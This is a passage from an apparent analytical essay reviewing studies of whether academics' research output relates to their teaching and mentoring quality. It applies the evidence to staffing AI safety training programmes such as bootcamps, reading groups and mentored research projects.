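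The overall correlation between student ratings and number of publications was 0.03. As Marsh had predicted, academics who spent more time on research tended to spend less on teaching, with a correlation of −0.33. But neither amount of time had a significant effect on results once the model allowed for ability, so time contributed almost nothing to the overall correlation. Self-rated teaching ability had an effect of 0.28 on student ratings, and self-rated research ability had an effect of 0.53 on publications, but the two self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.10. Multiplying the three numbers gives a contribution from ability of about 0.015, which left very little for the competition over time to cancel.

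Self-ratings measure ability imperfectly, but people who rate themselves highly on one ability usually do so on others, which should have pushed the 0.10 up. The sample size is a bigger limitation, because with 182 people an observed correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.17.

The correlation was no higher among academics who strongly believed that research improved their teaching, or the reverse, than among those who did not. When another team interviewed academics about the earlier review, one called it "total twaddle and rubbish". Sincere belief that one's research helps one's teaching therefore seems to be poor evidence that it does, and much of the case in AI safety consists of such beliefs. The correlation was highest among people who spent the largest share of their time teaching, and negative among those who spent the smallest, which roughly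 fits the view that field-builders should do a little research. But Marsh and Hattie tested many possible moderators, so one could easily look promising by chance, and they did not treat this one as an exception to their general conclusion.

Marsh and Hattie also tested a weak version of the claim, taken from Ramsden and Moses, in which lecturers need not do research themselves as long as they work in a department that is strong in research. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the claim that combined organizations do better. They found no significant relationship between a department's average research and its average teaching, and concluded that departmental culture has little or no effect. That conclusion is too firm, because with only 20 departments a correlation would have to be about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate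 benefit.

Hattie and Marsh cite Alexander Astin's 1993 study of more than 200 American colleges, which compared whole institutions. Students were less satisfied and developed less on most of his measures at colleges where the faculty was more oriented towards research. These colleges differ from others in many ways, including size, so research may not be the cause.

### Later grades and new majors at Northwestern

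Student questionnaires are a weak measure of teaching because, as Figlio and Schapiro point out, they often reward popularity or generous marking and are biased by gender, race and ethnicity. When colleagues rate teaching, they may assume that someone they know to be a distinguished researcher teaches well. Figlio and Schapiro avoided both problems by looking at what students did next.

They used records of all 15,662 first-year students who entered Northwestern University, a private research university near Chicago, between 2001 and 2008. They picked the 170 tenured professors who had taught at least 20 of these students in their first term. Earlier work had shown that students' first-term course choices were essentially unrelated to the professor's quality, so good teachers weren't simply getting good students.

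One measure of teaching was whether a professor's students later earned better grades in the same subject than their test scores, other grades and the subject's marking standards would predict. The other was the share of students that a professor converted to the subject, meaning students who had not planned to major in it but went on to take at least six more courses in it. About a third of the professors converted nobody. The correlation between the two measures was −0.025, so professors who inspired more students to continue did not tend to teach them more. AI safety programmes that count how many participants stay in the field may therefore find out little about how much those participants learned.

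To measure research, Figlio and Schapiro recorded whether a university committee had ever honoured each professor for a major prize, fellowship or similar achievement. The committee had honoured 57% of them. They also ranked professors within their departments by h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

The table compares a professor at the 75th percentile for teaching with one at the 25th. The 95% ranges follow from the standard errors that Figlio and Schapiro report.

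| Teaching measure | Research measure | Difference for the better teacher | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later grades | Chance of having been honoured | −1 percentage point | −15 to +12 |
| Students converted | Chance of having been honoured | −4 percentage points | −17 to +9 |
| Later grades | h-index rank | +3 percentile points | −8 to +15 |
| Students converted | h-index rank | +2 percentile points | −9 to +12 |

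These estimates are all close to zero, but their ranges are fairly wide, so Figlio and Schapiro are generous in calling them "precise zeroes" and saying they could have detected even very modest relationships. For later grades and h-index rank, the slope of 0.067 can be read roughly as a correlation, and its 95% range is about −0.16 to 0.29. The data rule out a strong relationship in either direction but are compatible with a correlation of 0.2.

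Schapiro was Northwestern's president at the time, and the paper argues for having famous researchers teach first-year students. Its main argument is that they attract students and staff even when their teaching is ordinary. Like GiveWell's growth, this helps with recruitment rather than teaching.

### What a near-zero correlation leaves open

All the people in these comparisons were academics, and most were researchers of some kind. If the main benefit comes from doing any research at all, comparing prolific researchers with less prolific ones will miss it. Hattie and Marsh similarly point out that most academics publish little, so their publication counts fall in a narrow range, which lowers the correlation. For example, suppose the correlation were 0.2 in a group with every level of research experience. If research output varied only 30% as much among academics, and everything else about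 the relationship stayed the same, their correlation would be about 0.06.

Hiring can also hide a benefit of research to teaching. If a university accepts a poor teacher only when the person is an exceptional researcher, its best researchers will include more poor teachers than they otherwise would, even if research improves everybody's teaching. Figlio and Schapiro checked for a version of this and found that assistant professors who left Northwestern had taught no better than those who later got tenure. Comparisons between researchers and full-time teachers cover a wider range of research output, but hiring affects them as well.

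Poor measures also weaken observed correlations. Suppose student ratings correlate at 0.5 with true teaching quality, publication counts correlate at 0.5 with true research quality, and the errors in the two measures are unrelated. The observed correlation will then be a quarter of the true one, so an observed 0.06 could come from a true correlation of 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.24 would leave about 94% of the variation in teaching quality unexplained.

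The subject matter may be the most important difference between these studies and AI safety training. About four-fifths of the courses in the Northwestern data were introductory, and introductory chemistry changes little from year to year, so an up-to-date lecturer has little advantage in teaching it. The same would be true of the first week of an AI safety course, when students learn why people worry about advanced AI, but less true of a project on techniques invented last year.

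### Newer studies and advanced courses

No meta-analysis since 2020 seems to have replaced the one from 1996. Individual studies since 2020, and two from slightly earlier, suggest that the correlation between research output and teaching quality depends on the level of the course and on how researchers measure teaching.

Maastricht University in the Netherlands randomly assigns students on the same course to different teachers. Palali, van Elk and colleagues (2017) used this in *Are good researchers also good teachers?* to compare teachers with stronger and weaker publication records. Master's students got higher grades from teachers with high-quality publications, but bachelor's students did not. Master's students rated these teachers no higher than others, and bachelor's students rated them lower, so a study that used only student ratings would have missed the benefit. *Teaching quality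 and academic research* (2016), which measured professors' teaching by their students' later performance, also found a mild positive relationship between teaching quality and publications in top journals.

Student questionnaires continue to give mixed results. Coccorese, Dell'Anno and Restaino (2024), in *Are outstanding researchers also top teachers?*, analysed a large number from 2017 to 2022. Students found lecturers clearer if they published actively, but less clear if they published in more prestigious journals and with many co-authors.

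In the largest recent study, *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, Biasi and Ma (2025) compared the text of about two million American course syllabi with 20 million academic articles to measure how current the course material was. They gave a syllabus a higher score the more it resembled recent articles in its field relative to older ones. A computing course that teaches Julia, a programming language from 2009, would score higher than one that teaches the much older Visual Basic. When a lecturer with publications took over a course from one without, the score rose by 0.077 according to the table of results, although the text gives 0.16. The increase was about twice as large in graduate courses, but too small to distinguish from zero in advanced undergraduate courses. Lecturers also taught newer material when their own research was close to the subject of the course.

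This is direct evidence that researchers write more current curricula, but the effect is small. By the paper's conversion, 0.077 corresponds to replacing about 4% of a typical syllabus, while the gap between syllabuses at the 25th and 75th percentiles corresponds to replacing 79%. Lecturers account for most of the differences between courses, but whether they publish explains only a little of that. The score also rose by about 0.1 shortly after a change of lecturer in general, and by about 0.06 on average over the later years. People who have taught the same course for a long time tend to leave it unchanged, so a specialist organization might get a similar benefit by giving its syllabus to a new person every few years. Part of the effect may also come from departments appointing a researcher because they have already decided to modernize a course.

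Newer material seems to help students. In Texas, students choosing a course could see the previous term's syllabus but not the updated one, so Biasi and Ma treated the updates as random from the student's point of view. Students whose courses were one standard deviation more current were 4% more likely to graduate and earned 7% more four to six years later. In the following year's version of the study, Biasi and Ma (2026) also report better grades and faster completion.

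These studies strengthen the case for using active researchers in advanced teaching more than in introductory teaching. They are a better reason than the 1996 average to use active researchers in a mentored research programme, but they do little to support using them for a five-day introduction.

### Building a link

Hattie and Marsh were annoyed to find politicians using their work to argue that universities should fund research and teaching separately. A British government white paper cited it as evidence that good teaching doesn't require research. They replied that a zero correlation is no reason to separate the two, since it means that as many people are good at both as are good at only one particular job. HEPI's *The relationship between teaching and research in UK universities* (2023) makes a different case for keeping them together. It accepts that separate institutions could supply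 businesses with graduates and research, but warns that businesses might find them harder to work with.

Hattie and Marsh think that universities could create the link they claim to have. New Zealand law expects most university teaching to come from people who are active in advancing knowledge, and in 1999 government auditors asked each university how it connected the two. Hattie and Marsh report that one large university searched its own policies and found that its mission statement promised research-based teaching, but its employment contracts listed research and teaching as separate duties. The university gave awards for teaching and held dinners to celebrate research, but declined to create an award for people who excelled at both. Promotion to senior lecturer was the only career decision for which it asked how someone had applied research to teaching.

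They propose that universities hire and promote people who are good at both, have their best researchers teach at every level, and judge courses partly by whether students know current research and can carry out an investigation. They have not shown that any of this raises the correlation. The case study covers one university and does not compare it with one that rewarded the connection.

A small AI safety programme should find it easier than a university to hire people who are good at both research and teaching. If the two abilities are unrelated, about a quarter of researchers are above average at both, but only 4% are in the top fifth at both. A university with thousands of posts to fill will hire many people who are good at one and mediocre at the other. A bootcamp that needs four teachers can look for people who excel at both, provided that it tests applicants' teaching instead of inferring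 it from their papers.

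## Student results under researchers and under full-time teachers

Comparing professors with one another doesn't show whether a training programme should hire a researcher or a full-time teacher. American universities employ both. Professors on the tenure track must publish to win a permanent post, while lecturers off the track mainly teach, on contracts the university can decline to renew. *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?* (Figlio, Schapiro and Soter, 2015) compared the two groups, following the same Northwestern students as Figlio and Schapiro's later work on tenured professors.

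### First-term classes at Northwestern

These students took 56,599 classes in their first term. For each class, Figlio and colleagues looked up the student's grade in his or her next class in the same subject. A teacher who marks generously can raise the first grade but usually doesn't give the next one.

Students who started a subject with a lecturer earned 0.185 grade points more in their next class than students who started with a professor. An A is worth 4 points, and the average grade in the next class was 3.39. Part of this gap could be a selection effect, so the study narrowed the comparison in two steps.

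The first step compared each student's results across subjects. Suppose a student took economics with a lecturer and history with a professor. If she then did better in her next economics class than in her next history class, her general intelligence and diligence cannot be the reason, because she brought them to both. With this control, the gap fell to 0.120. But lecturers might teach more often in subjects where the next class is easy. The second step therefore compared students who took the same next class, some of whom had started with a lecturer and some with a professor. In simplified form,

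next grade = student's usual level + standard of the next class + δ × *L* + error,

where *L* is 1 if a lecturer taught the first class and 0 if a professor did. The estimate of δ was 0.060, with a 95% range of 0.046 to 0.074. This is as if about one student in seven had moved up from a B+ to an A−. Students who started with a lecturer were also about 7 percentage points more likely to take another class in the subject, although that figure has only the first control.

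The gap grew to 0.079 when the comparison left out the subject in which each student planned to major. It should have shrunk if the result arose because students chose lecturers in subjects they expected to be good at. The gap also remained among students who had no choice of teacher, and it was positive in all eight years of the data.

Some students gained much more than others from starting with a lecturer. The table shows how much these students' next grade rose, grouped by how well the admissions office had expected them to do.

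| Students | Share of all students | All subjects | Third of subjects with the toughest marking | Third with the easiest marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest on entry | 17% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Middle group | 57% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Weakest on entry | 26% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The strongest students did about as well with either kind of teacher. Their marks in some subjects were already too high to improve much, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because 45% of their grades in the toughest-marking subjects were a B+ or lower. In those subjects, the weakest students gained about three times as much as the average student from having a full-time teacher. These students averaged 1316 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, so they were weak only by Northwestern's standards.

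### Why the lecturers did better

Most of Northwestern's lecturers were full-time teachers with a long connection to the university, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, rather than the temporary staff whom many American universities hire by the term. They often had renewable three-year contracts, and most were on at least their second.

The blog summarizes a 2021 article, *Staffing the Higher Education Classroom*, in which Figlio and Schapiro examined how teaching quality varied within each group. The average gap came mainly from a few tenured professors who taught first-year students very badly. A lecturer who taught that badly would probably have lost the job and disappeared from the data. A few such professors can be enough to produce the gap. If one professor in ten lowered students' grades in their next course by 0.6 points and the rest taught exactly as well as the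 lecturers, the average gap would be 0.06 points.

So the Northwestern result may have more to do with dismissing bad teachers than with research. That would fit the finding that, among the university's tenured professors, the better researchers taught neither better nor worse. An AI safety programme could avoid most of the disadvantage that Northwestern's professors showed by not inviting back researchers who teach badly. But it would have no reason to expect researchers to teach better than its full-time teachers at this level, and the full-time teachers have more time to teach.

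Figlio and colleagues suggest that hiring some people mainly for research and others mainly for teaching may be an efficient answer to a university's multitasking problem, in line with Holmström and Milgrom's model. They also warn that Northwestern may attract better lecturers than most universities can, and that their result may not apply to advanced courses.

### Random assignment at Maastricht

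The study of Maastricht University by Palali and colleagues covers both levels. In the university's School of Business and Economics, senior staff give the lectures and set the exam, and students work through problems with a tutor in tutorials of up to 16 people. The school assigns both students and tutors to these tutorial groups at random. Everyone on the course takes the same exam, and each tutor usually marks one part of every student's paper, so tutors have little opportunity to favour their own groups.

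These tutorials resemble AI safety courses more than university lectures do, because the tutor, like a BlueDot facilitator, leads a small discussion of material that somebody else has chosen.

Palali and colleagues counted each tutor's publications over the previous four years and used the school's list to sort the journals into levels A, B and C. The next table gives the difference in exam grade, on a scale of 1 to 10, for students whose tutor had at least one A-level publication. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

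| Students | Number of grades | Difference in grade | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year bachelor's | 784 | +0.15 | −0.83 to +1.14 |
| Second- and third-year bachelor's | 1,970 | +0.02 | −0.94 to +0.99 |
| Master's | 3,033 | +0.38 | +0.11 to +0.65 |

The master's result is fairly large. A tutor with an A-level publication raised grades by a little over a quarter of the group's standard deviation, which was 1.37. This estimate is from the 2017 working paper. A blog post about the journal version, *If you invest in research, do you get great teaching?*, gives a slightly higher figure of 0.446.

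In the 2018 journal version, Palali and colleagues say that strong publications lead to higher grades "only for master students". The working paper's figures do not support "only", because they are too imprecise to show whether bachelor's students benefit too. The ranges for bachelor's students include a benefit twice as large as the one found for master's students, and also a loss of the same size. The master's and later bachelor's estimates differ by 0.36, with a 95% range of about −0.6 to 1.4.

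Other evidence makes a difference between levels of study more believable. Palali and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Arnold of economics teaching at Erasmus University Rotterdam, which compared staff who met the criteria for a research fellowship with staff who did not. Students rated the first group lower in the first two years of the bachelor's degree, and higher in the third year and the master's. The study relied on student ratings without random assignment, so its design is weaker than that of the Maastricht study, but it shows the change between levels more clearly. Biasi and Ma's finding that researchers update graduate syllabuses more than undergraduate ones also supports a difference between levels.

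### How much research a tutor needs

For a training programme deciding whether its teachers should keep a research project going, the most relevant tutors at Maastricht are those with modest publication records. A bootcamp teacher who spends Fridays on a small experiment has more in common with them than with tutors who publish in leading journals. Master's students whose tutor had published anything in the four years scored 0.11 higher, but the range of −0.12 to +0.33 includes zero. The tutor's total number of publications made no clear difference either. The benefit was clear only for tutors who published in leading journals, where each additional A-level publication came with a rise of 0.20.

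Even the result for leading journals may come from something other than research. The school promotes people largely for their publications, so the tutors with A-level papers also tended to hold higher posts. When Palali and colleagues compared tutors of the same rank, the master's estimate fell to 0.26, and its range widened to include both zero and a benefit of 0.77. The data cannot separate the effect of publishing from the effect of seniority or of whatever else earned these tutors their promotions.

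The usable sample is also much smaller than the 80,000 grades the school supplied. Students could be matched to tutors only if they had filled in a course evaluation, and those who had done so had grades about 0.4 higher. Publication records were available only for tutors who had worked at the school throughout the period. That left 5,934 observations and 83 tutors, of whom 35 had an A-level publication. Only 69 of the 408 courses (counting each year separately) had more than one tutor in the data, and all the useful comparisons come from those 69. The final sample includes no tutors who were doctoral students, which is unfortunate because many teaching assistants on AI safety courses are at a similar stage.

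All the students on a course used the same material and took the same exam, so the better grades cannot have come from a more current syllabus. The tutors must have explained the material better, asked better questions or motivated their students more. Palali and colleagues think a researcher's expertise helps more in specialized courses, partly because staff often teach subjects close to their own research. If they are right, this benefit adds to any gain from letting researchers choose what a course covers. A study of courses with a common syllabus cannot measure that second gain.

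### Bocconi's professors and their students' earnings

Bocconi University in Milan once assigned students to professors at random for whole courses. *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) follows 1,206 students who entered in 1998. Within each degree programme, a popular compulsory course ran in as many as ten parallel classes, and all its professors had to follow the same syllabus and use the same exam. The university drew new classes for each course, so the study could separate one professor's effect from another's. That would have been impossible in later years, when students stayed in the same class for all their courses.

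The study measured how well each professor's students did in later courses and used tax records to measure their earnings in 2004, usually a year or two after graduation. Good teaching affected earnings more than grades. The professors who most improved the later grades of high-ability students also tended to raise those students' earnings the most, but for low-ability students the two effects were largely unrelated. Professors who taught the ablest students well were often not the best for the least able.

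Given that last finding, an organization that runs both an open introductory course and a selective bootcamp should not assume that its best bootcamp teacher would also be its best teacher for beginners, whether or not that person does research.

The 2014 version of the study also looked at the professors' research. Palali and colleagues report that professors with a higher h-index tended to be less effective teachers. The relationship between citations per year and teaching effectiveness was positive but too weak to distinguish from zero. An h-index can only rise, so a professor with a high one may have done most of their research twenty years earlier. Citations per year reflect current activity a little better, although old papers continue to collect them. The courses were compulsory and mostly in the first two years, so the results are weak evidence of how these professors would have taught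 an advanced seminar.

Bocconi's records also give reason to doubt the quick feedback that course teams get from participants. Braga and colleagues had earlier used the same data to find that teachers whose students did better in later courses often received worse ratings. Conversable Economist describes a similar result from the US Naval Academy, where students cannot choose or change their instructors. Insler, McQuoid and two colleagues found that instructors who raised scores on a common final exam also raised performance in the following course, while those who gave easy grades lowered it. Their explanation is that easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is. So although training has its own fast feedback loop, a programme that kept its most popular teachers might be keeping less effective ones.

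### When a university demands more research

Students in these studies were assigned to teachers at random, but teachers were not assigned at random to do research. The Maastricht tutors who publish in leading journals might have taught master's students well anyway. If so, the result could help an organization decide whom to hire, but it would not show that tutors have to keep doing research to teach well.

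Testing whether research affects teaching would require changing how much research the same people do. De Philippis (2021) comes closest in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, which studies Bocconi professors after their incentives to publish grew stronger. The professors moved effort from teaching to research, as the multitask model predicts.

Professors with less research ability left the university when its research requirements became tighter. They were also worse teachers on average, because research and teaching ability were positively correlated. Tighter requirements could therefore make a university's teaching better or worse, depending on whether it gained more from these departures than it lost from the remaining professors putting less effort into teaching.

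This positive correlation differs from the near-zero ones found elsewhere and from the negative result for the h-index at the same university. This may be partly because De Philippis estimated ability, while an h-index reflects work accumulated over a career. Two professors of equal ability can have very different h-indexes if one is twenty years older.

A small AI safety bootcamp with four teachers will lose teaching effort as soon as it starts to reward papers, but it may wait years for a teacher to leave, and the one who leaves may not be the worst. It could get most of the benefit of better staff by hiring more carefully. The study is evidence against pressing existing teachers to publish. It is weaker evidence against letting them do research they want to do, since professors who respond to a reward may be doing work they would not otherwise have chosen.

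### Whether teaching improves research

Teaching can also affect research. Feldon and colleagues tested this in *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, published in *Science* in 2011. They collected research proposals that early-career graduate students in science and engineering wrote at the beginning and end of an academic year. Some students both taught and did research, while others only did research. The team scored all the proposals against the same criteria and adjusted for initial differences between the groups.

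The students who taught improved more at forming testable hypotheses and designing valid experiments. Feldon and colleagues proposed that guiding others through an investigation gives a teacher practice in the same skills. For example, a teacher who explains to beginners why an experiment needs a control group may notice sooner when their own lacks one.

The students were not randomly assigned to teach, and statistical controls cannot remove every difference between those who taught and those who didn't. A better proposal also may not lead to a better discovery. Still, scored samples of work are much stronger evidence than asking researchers whether teaching helped them, and the result goes against the common advice that young scientists should avoid teaching to focus on their research.

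If working as a teaching assistant also improves a junior researcher's experiments, as the finding suggests, an AI safety organization loses less than an hour of research for each hour of teaching. This benefit probably depends on what the researcher teaches. Guiding participants through an open-ended experiment should give more practice than leading a discussion of an introductory article, and an established researcher may have little to learn from either. The study does not show that participants learn more from someone who does research.

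### Which AI safety courses are introductory

How quickly a course's material changes and how much its teacher can decide are better guides to where it belongs than its title.

BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* is close to an introductory class. Most of its participants are new to the subject, and they discuss readings that the facilitator didn't choose. MIT AI Alignment's reading group is similar. The Northwestern result suggests that people running such courses should look for good teachers, keep them for years and stop using poor ones, without worrying much about whether they do research. But AI changes so quickly that even an introduction can go out of date within months, so an active researcher might contribute more by revising the syllabus than by leading a discussion.

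BlueDot is also large enough to run its own version of the Maastricht study. With 800 participants in 100 groups of eight, it could put active researchers in charge of half the groups and experienced facilitators in charge of the rest, and assign participants at random among the groups that met at a time they could attend. Everyone would sit the same test, marked by people who did not know which group each participant came from. If differences between groups accounted for 5% of the variation in scores, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. The benefit for Maastricht's master's students was slightly larger than that, so one round could detect a similar benefit, but a smaller one would take several rounds. It would probably be hard to find fifty researchers with time to lead a group.

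It is harder to say which kind of teacher would suit ARENA. Its few, carefully selected participants are more like master's students, or like the strongest students at Northwestern, who did equally well with either kind of teacher. But much of what a machine-learning engineer needs is standard technique that changes slowly, and a patient full-time teacher can explain it as well as a researcher can. Sessions on recent safety methods are closer to an advanced seminar, where a researcher's own experience with a method should help more. A bootcamp could have its own staff teach the standard techniques and visiting researchers teach the newer material.

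Projects at MATS and LASR Labs are more open-ended than an advanced seminar. They have no common exam or fixed syllabus, and the supervisor has to help choose a problem whose answer nobody knows. The nearest university equivalent is supervising a doctoral student.

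## Whether better researchers train better researchers

A doctoral supervisor gives a student a problem, teaches the methods it needs, criticizes the results and introduces the student to people who may later hire them. A full-time teacher can do some of this, such as explaining a standard method or finding a gap in an argument. Choosing a problem is harder without research experience, so doing research should improve that part of training most.

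### Choosing a problem

Choosing a good project partly means predicting whether the trainee can finish it. Suppose that only 30% of promising ideas can be finished in thirteen weeks. If a supervisor judges 80% of ideas correctly, 63% of the projects they approve will be feasible. If they judge 60% correctly, only 39% will be. These accuracies are invented, but they show how much a moderate difference in judgement could matter to a group of trainees. A mistake also does more harm in a short programme. A trainee at LASR Labs who discovers after five weeks that a problem is hopeless has eight weeks left, whereas a doctoral student would have years to find another.

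Some of this judgement goes out of date. Someone who did research five years ago can still recognize a vague question, but may propose an experiment that a free software package now runs in an afternoon, or one that another group has already started. A yearly list of good problems from outside researchers would help at the start, but projects often change after the first results.

The available studies don't measure problem choice separately. They follow trainees' later careers, which also depend on the supervisor's methods, criticism and contacts.

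### Why good supervisors have good students

A supervisor who chose two trainees from a hundred applicants would usually get better results than one who chose two from three, even if supervisors had no effect. Students also choose their supervisors. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had been selective about their mentors. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*.

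In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 239,931 pairs of mentors and trainees in the biosciences and counted the trainees' papers in highly cited journals. A mentor's h-index at the start of training had a correlation of 0.17 with the trainee's yearly rate of such papers in the five years after training. The trainee's own rate during training had a correlation of 0.82 with that later rate. The second correlation includes the effect of any help the mentor gave, but much of it could come from differences in ability that existed before the two met.

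### The dismissals of 1933

A fair test needs supervisors to change for reasons unrelated to their students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany as such a test. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, the great majority because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Those dismissed were 18% of the professors but had produced 47% of the professors' research, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen professors, while fifteen of the 33 departments lost none.

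Waldinger followed 690 students who received doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to articles published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, and averaged the scores within each department. In simplified form, his model was

student's result = β × (average score of professors) + γ × (students per professor) + department's usual level + year's usual level + error.

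The department's usual level accounts for the fact that Göttingen always attracted strong students, and the year's usual level accounts for policies that affected the whole country. Waldinger estimated β using only the changes in professors' average scores that the dismissals caused.

He could separate the effect of professors' quality from the effect of their number because the dismissals did not always lower average quality. If three professors have quality scores of 1, 2 and 3, losing the best one lowers the average from 2 to 1.5, while losing the weakest raises it to 2.5. The number of students per professor rises equally in both cases. Ten departments had a higher average after the dismissals.

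The table shows the estimated effect of a department whose professors were one standard deviation better.

| Student's result | Average for all students | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Other mathematicians ever cited their work | 30% | +16 percentage points |
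| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are very large, at about half of the average or more in every row. Times Higher Education reported that the careers of highly cited professors' students suffered most, so the supervisor seems to have mattered as well as the department. The comparison would mislead if able students avoided the damaged departments after 1933, which they could have done, since the average student changed university about once. This is less of a worry for students who were already writing their dissertations.

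Waldinger's result is the best evidence that students learn more from stronger researchers, and it fits the benefit that master's students at Maastricht got from tutors with leading publications. It is weaker evidence that supervisors have to keep doing research, because the scores measure a recent record rather than current activity. A professor who stopped work in 1933 kept the same score. Van Ours and Ridder, whom Waldinger cites, came closer to testing this in a Dutch study. They found that economics students supervised by more active researchers were less likely to drop out, although this may be a selection effect.

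### When a supervisor leaves

Losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation could harm a student whatever the quality of the replacement. A study of a leading physics programme in Japan helps to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the replacement's quality. Applicants to the programme named the supervisors they wanted and could enter only if one of them accepted, so students and supervisors were strongly sorted. But when a supervisor retired, moved or died, the students usually stayed and continued under someone else.

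Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, reasoned that if supervisors differ in quality, changing supervisor will make students' progress more variable, because some students will gain and others will lose. They therefore compared the variation in progress for groups that changed supervisor and groups that did not, and used the extra variation to estimate the minimum amount by which supervisors differ. Having a supervisor who was one standard deviation better raised a doctoral student's research progress by 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.64 first-authored papers in top journals.

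Changing supervisors neither helped nor harmed students on average, which counts against disruption as the explanation. Substantial differences between supervisors also remained when Kikuchi and Nakajima did not count papers that students wrote with their supervisors, so the better supervisors were doing more than adding students' names to their own papers.

However, "better" in this study means better at improving students' research, so a patient supervisor with few publications could rank above a famous one. The result shows that choosing the right mentor matters a great deal, but not whether a programme should judge mentors by their papers or by their former students.

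### Mentors who later won prizes

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to find a kind of research skill that students could not see when they chose a mentor. Their data cover 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who matched on eleven measures, including publications, citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. If students choose mentors by their visible records, the future winner should not have attracted better students than the others did.

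Ma and colleagues counted only the future winners' students who graduated before their mentor won the prize. These students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves as students of the matched mentors. After Ma and colleagues allowed for other differences, including the students' own citations, the odds were 2.1 times as high. The advantage was about the same for students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize.

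Both groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years the future winners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the other group, and then they overtook them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the winners' students had learned tacit skills, such as how to select a problem, frame a question and present a result. This would explain the late advantage better than a mentor's introductions, which would have helped early on. But students may know things that eleven measures don't capture, for example that a professor with an ordinary record is working on something remarkable, and the best students may be the most likely to notice.

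If the explanation is right, a programme that ranks possible mentors by h-index will miss the skill that matters most, because mentors in the same group had similar h-indexes. The benefit would also take a long time to appear, and a survey one year after the programme would have favoured the wrong mentors.

### Skill, reputation and contacts

Some of a mentor's help comes through connections. In the regressions by Ma and colleagues, researchers mentored by a future prizewinner had 2.1 times the odds of winning a prize but only 1.4 times the odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences. Those with a mentor in the Academy had 2.1 times the odds of election and about 1.5 times the odds of a prize. Existing members elect new ones, so the mentor's connections probably explain part of the difference.

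Working with a well-known scientist also seems to help people who were not formally that scientist's students. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) compares junior researchers who had written a paper with a highly cited scientist to peers whose early careers looked similar. The first group kept an advantage for the rest of their careers and were more likely to become highly cited themselves. Researchers at less prestigious institutions benefited most. They probably had the fewest contacts, but they may also have had the weakest training, so the pattern doesn't show whether the famous co-author supplied contacts or training.

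*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) covers the 100 most prominent researchers in each of eight fields. More than 95% of them had at least one of four early advantages, such as writing with other prominent researchers. This is weak evidence on whether better researchers train better researchers, because the sample contains only people who succeeded.

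Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that a department's quality mattered greatly to its doctoral students but did not affect its professors' productivity. Professors were more productive when they had good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. He concluded that a department matters more to young researchers who don't yet have a professional network outside it. Newcomers to AI safety are in much the same position.

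Whether a job came from skill or from a recommendation makes little difference to the trainee, but it matters to the field. If two equally able people apply for one post and a mentor's phone call decides it, the field gains nothing from the call. Contacts do benefit the field when they help an employer find an able person it would have overlooked, or bring together collaborators who would not have met. But programmes that count jobs will credit their mentors' teaching with some of the effect of the mentors' contacts.

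All these supervisors worked at institutions that did research, so the studies cannot show whether a trainee learns more inside a research organization than from a visiting mentor at a specialist one. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Feldon and others suggesting that postdoctoral researchers and senior students may do more for a doctoral student's skills than faculty mentoring does. If that holds in AI safety, a combined organization could have an advantage over one that relies on visiting mentors, because its trainees can also ask the researchers working around them. A programme that places its trainees in a research group's office would have the same advantage.

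### How many trainees a supervisor can help

Strong researchers attract many students, which leaves less time for each. Over thirteen weeks, a mentor with five hours a week can give two trainees 32.5 hours each, or ten trainees 6.5 hours each.

Mathematicians provide the longest record of this. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many students each mathematician's students went on to train. To find the number expected by chance, they repeatedly reassigned students at random among mentors, keeping graduation dates the same.

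People whose mentors trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained at least ten, their students from the first third of their careers trained 29% more than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer. The mentors may have had less time for each student as they grew busier, or ambitious students may have preferred them when they were young. The number of students a person trains is an odd measure of success, though among these mathematicians it rose with the number of publications.

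Other data also indicate that a mentor's early students do better. Ma and colleagues found that students who came later in a mentor's career, or whose mentor had more students, were less likely to win prizes. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that students of early-career supervisors were cited more, especially among the most-cited students. Students of older supervisors did better only on a measure of how far research turns later work away from what came before, and only at the top of its range. An AI safety programme that can't recruit famous mentors may therefore lose less than it fears by using good researchers who are a few years into their careers.

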